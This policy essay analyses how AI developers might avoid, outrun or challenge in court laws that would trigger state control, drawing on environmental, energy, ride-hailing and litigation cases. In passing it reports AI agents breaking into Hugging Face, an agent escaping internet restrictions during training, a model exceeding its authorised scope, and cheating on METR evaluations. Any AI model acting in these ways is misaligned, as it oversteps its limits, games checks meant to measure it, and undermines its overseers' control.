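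The careful choice also assumes that the trigger depends on the developer's own model. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's provision on superintelligence, for example, would apply regardless of who built it. If a government acted against every leading laboratory once any of them reached a dangerous level, one developer could not delay state control by slowing down. Its fastest rival's progress would determine the timing, so the developer would have the same reason to hurry as under a fixed date.

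### Landowners who cut their trees early

The best statistical evidence that firms and individuals act before a rule applies to them comes from American forest owners. The Endangered Species Act protects the habitat of the red-cockaded woodpecker, but a landowner faces restrictions only once the birds live on the land. The birds usually nest in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner can legally keep them from settling there by cutting the trees before they reach that age.

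Under the guidelines of 1985, owners had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony of woodpeckers. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, cite estimates that protecting 200 acres cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. In their model, an owner cuts early when:

g × d × (B − A) > C

Here g is the chance that woodpeckers will move in, d is the chance that officials will find them, B is the value of developing the land later, A is what the owner could still earn under the restrictions, and C is the cost of cutting early. An owner who stood to lose $200,000 and put the chance of both events at 10% would cut early if doing so cost less than $20,000. Better detection raises d, which makes early cutting more attractive.

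Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina that government surveyors had visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They counted known woodpecker colonies around each plot and controlled for the age, value and species of the trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated chance of harvest between the surveys was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies. The average age at harvest was up to 3.3 years lower in areas with many colonies than in areas with few.

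A small number of owners probably changed their plans much more drastically than the average suggests. One of them, Ben Cone, began cutting his trees at 40 years instead of 80. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of mature pine in the region, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies under ideal conditions. But the law also saved trees where the birds already lived, and the data could not show which effect was larger. The results were statistically significant for colonies within 10 or 15 miles of a plot but not for those within 5 miles.

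*Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, a separate study by Zhang, similarly found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber and to clear-cut it. But Lueck and Michael (2004) later found little evidence of early cutting in data from the 1990s. By then the government had proposed roughly halving the acreage that owners had to protect. From 1995 it also promised owners who looked after their existing birds that it would not add restrictions if more arrived. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that lighter and more predictable restrictions reduced the rush to cut.

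Owners in the woodpecker case took their profit early, as Long's oil company does, but they also removed the old trees that would have triggered the law. A simpler race took place in North Carolina in early 1999, after state regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly area within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

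### Old power plants with a lasting exemption

Governments often exempt whatever already exists when a new rule takes effect. This encourages firms to build before the deadline and to keep old assets running long afterwards.

In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired boilers to meet costly limits on sulphur dioxide but left existing ones largely exempt. Lawmakers expected the old plants to close after a working life of about 30 years. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), an early draft of a study of the exemption, reports that more than 40% of the boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

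The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), compares exempt boilers with regulated ones and accounts for differences in state sulphur rules. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. The study estimates that the extra pollution causes up to $2.5 billion in harm a year. It measures what an exemption was worth to firms that already had one, and does not show that anyone hurried to build a boiler before 1977.

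Some owners spent heavily to keep the exemption. According to court documents described by Bialek and colleagues, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. The company would normally have scrapped them, but it instead replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, even though the new parts cost several times as much as the original generating units. By law, a boiler lost its exemption after a substantial modification that increased emissions, but the government enforced this lightly for many years.

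An AI model goes out of date much faster than a boiler, so exempting an existing model might be worth only a year or two of sales, unless later versions inherit the exemption. If they do, a developer could behave like Duke Energy and keep rebuilding an old model to avoid the rules for a new one.

### Growing too big to ban

Some companies have deliberately grown faster than regulators could respond. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) applies its title term to businesses whose plans depend significantly on changing the law, such as Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy-sports company DraftKings. It describes three tactics: operating in legal grey areas, growing "too big to ban", and mobilizing customers for political support. DraftKings and its rival FanDuel paid millions to settle investigations, but they also used their customers to help win laws that allowed their business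 (Pollman and Barry, Oxford Law Blogs, 2017).

Growing before a cap took effect helped Uber in New York, though it did not prevent the cap. In 2015 the mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a temporary cap on the growth of ride-hailing companies. Uber added a feature to its app showing the long waits it claimed the cap would cause, and the city dropped the plan within days. The city froze most new licences in 2018, by which time the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000. Existing vehicles kept their licences, so the delay let Uber keep most of the business it had built.

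Collier, Dubal and Carter found a similar sequence more widely when they studied American cities, state legislatures and courts in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*. Uber first ignored the rules for taxis, and lawmakers then wrote separate rules for it, mostly on terms it could accept. These case studies cover companies that became famous partly because they succeeded. Aereo, by contrast, a start-up that relied on a disputed reading of copyright law to send broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt within months.

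Popularity would also protect an AI developer less against a takeover than against a ban. If New York had banned Uber, its customers would have lost their rides. A government that took over a popular chatbot could keep it running, and most users might not notice. Fast growth could even encourage state control if officials thought a private company was becoming too powerful.

### The start dates of current AI laws

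The EU AI Act's duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released in the EU before the duties began, but must comply from release for newer models. A developer close to finishing a model in the summer of 2025 could therefore have gained up to two years to comply by releasing it before 2 August.

OpenAI apparently made no such effort. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than a week too late for the transition period, although the deadline had been public for a year. xAI released Grok 4 before the deadline, on 9 July, but there is no sign that the deadline influenced the timing. Several companies release models every few months, so some releases will fall just before any given date.

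The likely explanation is that the transition period was worth very little. OpenAI had already said it would sign the EU's code of practice, and the Commission had no power to fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. This case is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do if missing a deadline meant state control.

The Commission's guidance may create a further advantage, because it counts later development as part of the same model. A model released in July 2025 and improved many times since might therefore keep its original release date. The benefit ends in August 2027, unlike the exemption for American boilers, which had no end date.

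California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. That gave companies enough time to bring forward a release, but not to plan and train a frontier model. The main benefit of releasing early was avoiding the transparency report that the law requires developers to publish with a new or substantially modified frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released major models in the last weeks of 2025, but each published safety documentation anyway.

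New York gave much more notice, with about a year between the governor signing the RAISE Act and the law taking effect on 1 January 2027. But a company that already complies with California's similar law has little new to avoid. If companies were racing to beat that date, there should have been a burst of early releases in late 2026, but OpenAI shelved a release instead.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would probably gain little by releasing a model before the bill became law, because the Commerce Secretary's emergency power would also cover models already in use. It could get around this by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download, since no later order could recall every copy, but this would also give its competitors the model for free.

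### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, leading developers slowed some of their work while Congress considered the FRONTIER Act. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

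A second pause followed within a month. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

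A firm that thought it had only a few months of freedom left would not normally pause. The pauses fit the reasoning about capability triggers better. After the Fable 5 restriction in June, developers had good reason to think that another serious incident could bring on state control, and slowing down after a break-in is one way to postpone that.

OpenAI would also have publicly acted in much the same way if it had been worried about the danger itself, lawsuits, or losing customers. Its stated reason was safety, and the reported test results support that explanation.

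The pauses were also limited. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to pace itself. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1.

Amodei's essay helps to distinguish two races that can look alike from outside. He proposed coordination among companies on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries, in addition to the embedded evaluators, which were the only step Anthropic committed to on its own. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

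A company racing its rivals may welcome a limit that binds everyone, because it can then slow down without falling behind, while a company racing the state is trying to grow before such a limit takes effect. Amodei and Altman's public position is much closer to that of a company racing its rivals, as is Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead. Support for a slowdown doesn't prove good intentions, though, because a leading company might also want one to preserve its lead.

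Investment also suggests that developers and their suppliers expect to keep most of the returns. If developers expected the state to seize their assets soon and without full compensation, they should be reluctant to borrow heavily for data centres that take years to pay off. But they and their suppliers have kept borrowing and building. This is weaker evidence about whether they expect the state to take only the models, because a data centre could still earn money from other customers.

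If AI developers are racing each other, a rival's release will change their schedules more than a vote in Congress will. A later start date for a state-control trigger will not slow them down, and an earlier one may not speed them up. If they begin racing to grow before the trigger takes effect, releases should start to cluster just before legal deadlines, and teams should move launch dates earlier in their internal plans after a bill advances. Exempting existing models would add to that rush. Public release dates show no such pattern so far, but no developer has yet faced a deadline after which it could come under state control.

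## Going to court to stop or delay state control

A developer that has failed to stay below a trigger, change it or act before it takes effect can still ask a court to stop the government. It has five main arguments under American law, which can win quite different outcomes.

| Claim | What the firm must show | What it usually wins | What the state can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | No statute or constitutional power covers the action | The order falls and the firm keeps control | Ask Congress for the power |
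| Flawed or unreasoned decision | Officials skipped a required step, ignored evidence or gave no good reason | The court annuls the decision or sends it back | Decide again with better reasons |
| Denial of due process | Officials gave no fair notice or chance to reply | Notice, the unclassified evidence and a hearing | Hold the hearing and reach the same result |
| Retaliation for speech | Officials acted because of what the firm said | An injunction against the punishment | Act again for a lawful reason |
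| Taking without compensation | The state took the firm's property | Money | Pay and keep the property |

A compensation claim is least useful to owners who care about control. The Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays, and in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) the Supreme Court said that courts should not block a taking when the owner can sue for the money afterwards.

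Owners may also get little or no compensation. In 1943 the government seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine to prevent a strike and ran it for over five months. The Supreme Court agreed in 1951 that this was a taking, and the company received $2,241.46. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan from the Federal Reserve. A judge found in 2015 that the Fed had no power to demand the shares, but he awarded the old shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the shareholders' claim. A government that took over an AI laboratory could similarly argue that the company was worth little, because officials could lawfully have stopped it from releasing its best model.

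Even a successful due process claim may leave the government's action in place. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The court sent the listing back for reconsideration but did not cancel it.

### The steel mills in 1952

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account, a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers, acting for the government.

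The steel companies sued and won by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Court held that a president's power to order a seizure must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised Truman's seizure of the mills. Two laws let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, too slow for the crisis. In 1947 Congress considered letting presidents seize plants in labour emergencies and decided against it. The Court also held that commanding the armed forces did not entitle Truman to take over factories at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

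The government wanted the companies to wait and claim compensation. The Court rejected this, partly because the damage from having officials run a business would be hard to measure. An AI developer could argue this even more strongly, since no payment would undo the copying of its weights or bring back researchers who had left.

A president who took over an AI laboratory today without a new law would face much the same objection. The Defense Production Act still lets the government put its own orders first, but the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The other law from the steel case, a 1948 provision on military supply, is still in force and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. Nobody has tested whether an AI model counts as such goods.

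A statute that created a state-control trigger would remove most of the Youngstown argument, because it would give the president the authority that was missing in that case. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in a separate opinion that courts have relied on ever since, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, doubtful when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president defies Congress. He added that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favour.

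The developer could still claim that it had not met the trigger's condition, or that the Constitution denied such a power even to Congress and the president together. If the trigger were purely numerical, a dispute over the condition might only be about the number of operations. If the trigger also required an official's finding, the developer would have much more to challenge.

### MetLife's challenge to an official finding

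The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important in December 2014. GE Capital escaped the same label by selling most of its business, but MetLife went to court. It argued first that the law did not cover it at all, and lost that point. Judge Rosemary Collyer nevertheless annulled the designation on 30 March 2016, because she found three faults in the council's reasoning:

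- The council's own guidance called for an assessment of how likely a company was to get into financial trouble. For MetLife, the council assumed the trouble and looked only at the damage that would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
- It predicted that MetLife's failure would harm other institutions, but did not estimate how much they would lose.
- It refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before, in a case about power-plant pollution, that an agency could not ignore cost when deciding whether regulation was appropriate.

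A developer could challenge a finding about a model's capabilities in the same way. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how the testers counted cheating. If a trigger did not say how to count it, an official who chose one of the higher figures would have to explain why, and would struggle to defend the choice if the agency had used the stricter method for other companies.

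A court victory like MetLife's can be temporary, because the agency can decide again and explain its decision better. The Financial Stability Oversight Council appealed instead, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration. In 2019 it adopted as official policy the two tests it had skipped, on the likelihood of trouble and on cost. It abandoned them in 2023, so a company designated after that could not have won simply by repeating MetLife's arguments.

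### Anthropic's win in San Francisco

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk for refusing to allow two military uses of Claude. It needed two because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had applied the label under two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit. The other lawsuit, in San Francisco, challenged the designation under section 3252 of the defence procurement code. It also challenged President Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on military contractors doing business with the company.

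On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the most detailed court ruling so far on how a government may punish an AI developer.

Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government's own documents helped a great deal. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the four-page memo behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Anthropic's limits on military use had been in place for two years, during which it received a Top Secret facility clearance, but the government punished the company the day after Dario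 Amodei published his refusal.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials do not normally negotiate like this with a company they suspect of sabotage.

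She also ruled for Anthropic on three other grounds:

- **Authority.** Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors.
- **Reasoning and procedure.** Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures, as the law required. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.
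- **Due process.** Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute, was that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Lin concluded that the company could easily have corrected this mistake if anyone had asked beforehand.

Anthropic lost on the claim most like Youngstown, that the president had no authority to issue his order to the agencies. It had mentioned several procurement laws only in passing, and Lin held that this did not show the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Telling agencies what not to buy is also much closer to a president's ordinary work than seizing a steel mill. This argument will probably always be difficult for a firm whose complaint is that the state has stopped buying from it.

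Lin cancelled the designation and Hegseth's ban, and she granted a permanent injunction. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### Anthropic's loss in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act defines risk more broadly, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude in this sense by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon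 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, objects that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had abandoned its claim about tampering with installed models. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic could still have supplied a less obedient model in a later update.

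Both rulings can be right about the statutes, because Section 3252 requires an adversary and the 2018 act does not. The D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and held only that the 2018 act did not require a bad motive.

The two courts are much harder to reconcile on the constitutional claims. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company over a contract term it considered essential, not over its views on AI regulation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Part of the difference is that Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private business, which had little to do with protecting military systems. But she also found the section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth issued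 it together with the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld, after the same dispute.

The courts also disagreed about notice. Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest under the 2018 act, and the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that Anthropic received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic (2026) said in its opening brief that it received the full written determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

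Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 2018 act to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

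Henderson's reading fits the statute's purpose better. Almost every software supplier decides what its product will refuse to do, so a definition that ignores motive lets the Secretary choose which of them count as security risks. The majority does have a fair textual point, since Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves every government contractor exposed and conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In the latest known step, the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In California,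 the government appealed in April against Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal against her August judgment is known.

### How long the firms waited

| Case | Government action | Interim relief | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel companies | 8 April 1952 | Injunction after 22 days, suspended the same day | Won after 55 days |
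| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | None | Won after 468 days |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | 27 February 2026 | Injunction after 27 days | Won after 181 days |
| Anthropic, Washington | 3 March 2026 | Refused after 36 days | Lost after 206 days |

The steel companies lost little in those 55 days, because the Supreme Court barred the government from changing wages while it considered the case. When they got their mills back, more than half a million workers went on strike for 53 days.

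MetLife's wait had more serious consequences. In January 2016, eleven weeks before it won in court, it announced plans to separate much of its American retail business, citing the prospect of stricter capital rules for designated companies. It completed the separation in 2017 even though it had won.

The San Francisco injunction probably prevented most of the damage to Anthropic. Before Lin granted it, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had since grown, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came while her injunction was in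 force.

The lawsuit also narrowed the section 3252 designation before any judge had ruled on it. Government lawyers said in court that the designation would not stop military contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so the Pentagon went on removing Claude. A successful rehearing may come too late to help Anthropic, because the Pentagon could have finished the removal by then. Anthropic still maintained relations with the rest of the government during the legal fight. On 17 April, nine days after the court's refusal, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the Mythos model.

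Interim relief can make even a weak case worth bringing. If a firm has a probability i of getting it, gains m for each month it keeps control, and waits t months for a judgment, the delay alone is worth:

i × m × t

If a company has a 40% chance of winning a court order that delays state control for six months, and it gains $1 billion from each month of delay, seeking the order has an expected value of $2.4 billion even if the company is certain to lose in the end. The delay can also last until the officials who began the case have left office, as it did for MetLife.

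Without interim relief, time works against the firm, and an AI model ages quickly. Suppose a seized model's monthly earnings would have fallen in a straight line to zero over a year. A firm that got it back after d days would have lost this share of the total:

1 − (1 − d / 365)²

The loss is 14% after 27 days, the time Anthropic took to get its injunction. It rises to 28% after the 55 days of the steel case, 75% after 181 days and 81% after 206. MetLife's 468 days would have lasted the model's whole commercial life. For a frontier developer, the decision on interim relief may therefore matter more than the final judgment.

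### How far judges defer on national security

Courts defer most to officials' predictions of danger and least to their readings of statutes. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges have had to interpret regulatory statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. The D.C. Circuit interpreted "manipulate" itself, but after reading the word broadly, it left the president and the Secretary to weigh the risks. Judges Katsas and Rao had asked at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

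Deference had been even stronger at the interim stage, when Henderson was also on the panel. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called its interests mainly financial. The court weighed them against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

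Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she ruled against the government because she found no facts to defer to. It had dropped its main technical claim, and it had threatened to compel Anthropic's help under the Defense Production Act a few days before calling the company a threat.

A government that took control of a developer under a capability trigger would probably have a much stronger case. It could cite test results, and the dispute might be over a biological weapon or an escaped model instead of a contract. Few judges would want to lift state control of such a model after a month of hurried briefing. The developer's best chance would be if an official had skipped a required step or complained about the company in public, but a well-advised government would avoid both mistakes.

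The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would limit review further by allowing a developer to bring only constitutional claims while an emergency order is provisional. The developer could still allege retaliation or a denial of due process, so an injunction as fast as Lin's would remain possible. But it would have to wait for the final order to argue, as MetLife did, that officials had reasoned badly or ignored their own methods.

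The provisional and final orders could last 135 days in total, and both Anthropic cases took longer than that to reach judgment. A court can still rule on an expired order if the same thing is likely to happen again. But the Secretary of Commerce could renew the order by making a new finding, and the developer might then have to challenge different reasons.

The act would strengthen a developer's position in one respect, because its procedure would be the only lawful way to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If a president improvised an order on that ground, as officials did with Fable 5, the developer could argue that he was defying Congress, and Jackson thought a president's power was weakest in that situation. That argument would be stronger than the steel companies' argument in 1952, when Congress had only declined to authorize seizures and had not passed a law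 forbidding them.

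## Designing triggers that are harder to avoid

Lawmakers can write a trigger with all these responses in mind, but each route they close makes another more attractive. Economists call this substitution. A firm will keep avoiding control as long as:

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) < B

Owners will stop avoiding a trigger for state control only when every available way of avoiding it costs them more than state control would. Suppose state control would cost them $30 billion, and they could stay below a compute threshold for $2 billion, divide the company for $5 billion or move it abroad for $20 billion. If lawmakers prevent the first, the owners will divide the company. If lawmakers prevent that too, the owners will move the company abroad, which is still $10 billion less than the cost of state control.

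What a developer does to avoid a trigger may also be worse for the government than the activity the trigger targeted. A developer that moves abroad, unlike one that trains a smaller model, is no longer within reach of its regulators. Critics of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for public ownership of AI companies told The Center Square that it would lead to offshoring. That seems more likely for start-ups than for the leading laboratories, which would need years to move their data centres and staff.

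*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a balance between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

| Metric | Strategies it invites | What it misses | What it wrongly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distillation, extra inference, several smaller models | Small models with strong reasoning | Large models that are no longer near the frontier |
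| Tested capability | Weak testing, or not looking for a danger at all | Dangers that nobody tested for | Models that do better on tests than in practice |
| Revenue | Delaying sales, keeping the best model for internal use | Laboratories that sell nothing | Big companies with minor AI projects |
| Research spending | Relabelling costs, having a partner pay | Firms that copy the leaders cheaply | Firms that spend heavily on harmless research |
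| Official discretion | Lobbying, concessions, becoming indispensable, lawsuits | Firms that officials favour | Firms that officials dislike |

Regulators could count inference compute as well as training compute, but they would struggle to measure it. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. For that rating, Ansari assumed that the operator would cooperate, but a developer trying to avoid a trigger would not.

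### Covering the whole company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of individual models. Its sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because plans count, the law would cover a developer before the end of its first year of spending at that level.

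A company-wide trigger removes most of the incentive to keep each model small. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly too small for the threshold in California's SB 1047, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that arise under a compute rule but not under a spending rule. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, when does training end? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, does the rule cover a successor that needs fewer operations?

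They argue that capability triggers would discourage developers from looking for dangerous properties in their own models, even though the public depends on developers to find them. A company-wide rule could also cover risks that don't come from a model's properties, such as the theft of a secret training method.

A firm could avoid a spending rule most obviously by dividing its research budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long dealt with similar tactics. Courts and regulators can hold owners responsible for a sham company, treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, or group together banks under common control. Only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so evasion should be easy to spot.

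That is convincing for sham subsidiaries but less so for real partnerships. If a cloud provider pays for a training run in return for access to the model, a lawyer could argue that the spending belongs to either firm. The sample law also depends on whether the research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities, so a developer might try to avoid it by describing its project as a specialised coding tool.

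The other weakness of a spending rule is that it covers only big spenders. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the rule would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this.

A trigger that measures a whole company could also give the state control of businesses unrelated to AI. If Google's AI spending triggered the rule, the government would presumably want its frontier models, not its advertising business. The law can measure the whole group and still limit the state's power to the AI division. Sanders's bill is harsher. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), it would make companies spin off their AI businesses and stop those businesses from sharing staff or finance with firms outside AI. That would make it harder to hide AI work inside a conglomerate,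 but it would also break up useful collaborations.

### Replacing "and" with "or"

The top tier of the FRONTIER Act covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A developer with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in spending is not covered. If meeting either threshold were enough, its revenue would qualify it.

The difference matters even more for a developer just inside the tier. Suppose it has $6 billion in revenue and $10.5 billion in AI spending. Under the "and" rule, it could choose the easier metric to reduce and leave the tier by reclassifying a little over $500 million of spending. Under an "or" rule, it would also have to give up $1 billion in revenue.

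The broader rule would also cover two groups of firms that the current one leaves out. Laboratories with hardly any sales would enter the tier once they had spent $10 billion. Large companies from other industries, such as banks or carmakers, would enter it once they had trained a single model above 10^26 operations. The revenue test of about $1.7 billion a year would exclude very few of these companies, since even the thousandth-largest American company takes in roughly $2 billion. Keeping them out would depend on the compute condition, which will exclude fewer of them as computing gets cheaper.

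Lawmakers could exclude most of these companies by covering only developers that have either spent at least $10 billion on AI, or have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | "And" rule | "Or" rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in the example | $6 billion | $9 billion | Escapes | Covered | Covered |
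| Laboratory with few customers | $0.1 billion | $12 billion | Escapes | Covered | Covered |
| Bank with one large model | $60 billion | $0.5 billion | Escapes | Covered | Escapes |
| Leading AI company | $80 billion | $60 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Anthropic has also proposed an "or" rule. In October 2026 it shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft builds on the company's June framework, which would cover the developer of a very large model if it had either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

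The technology investor David Sacks objected that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because it starts at 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If the draft keeps the framework's financial conditions, it would cover few start-ups soon. But all three thresholds are fixed while the industry is growing quickly, so his concern about the longer term is fair.

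### Gradual duties in place of one large jump

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is the clearest recent proposal for a large jump. It would take half the stock of any AI company with at least $200 million in annual sales, and a public commission would vote the shares. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), based on a summary of the bill, gives the threshold as $200 million in AI sales. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the idea, read the text as counting receipts from all sources and covering companies such as Tesla, Nvidia and Dell.

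The bill includes provisions against some forms of avoidance. It would tax newly issued shares so that a company could not dilute the government's half, and override corporate charters. It would also give the government board seats in proportion to its stake, which would weaken the protection that OpenAI and Anthropic get from letting a foundation or a trust choose directors.

The threshold itself is easy to exploit. If a company's value is proportional to its sales, its owners' stake is worth as much at $200 million in sales as it would be at $400 million after they lost half the company. Any firm that expected its sales to end up between those figures would do better to turn customers away to stay below the threshold.

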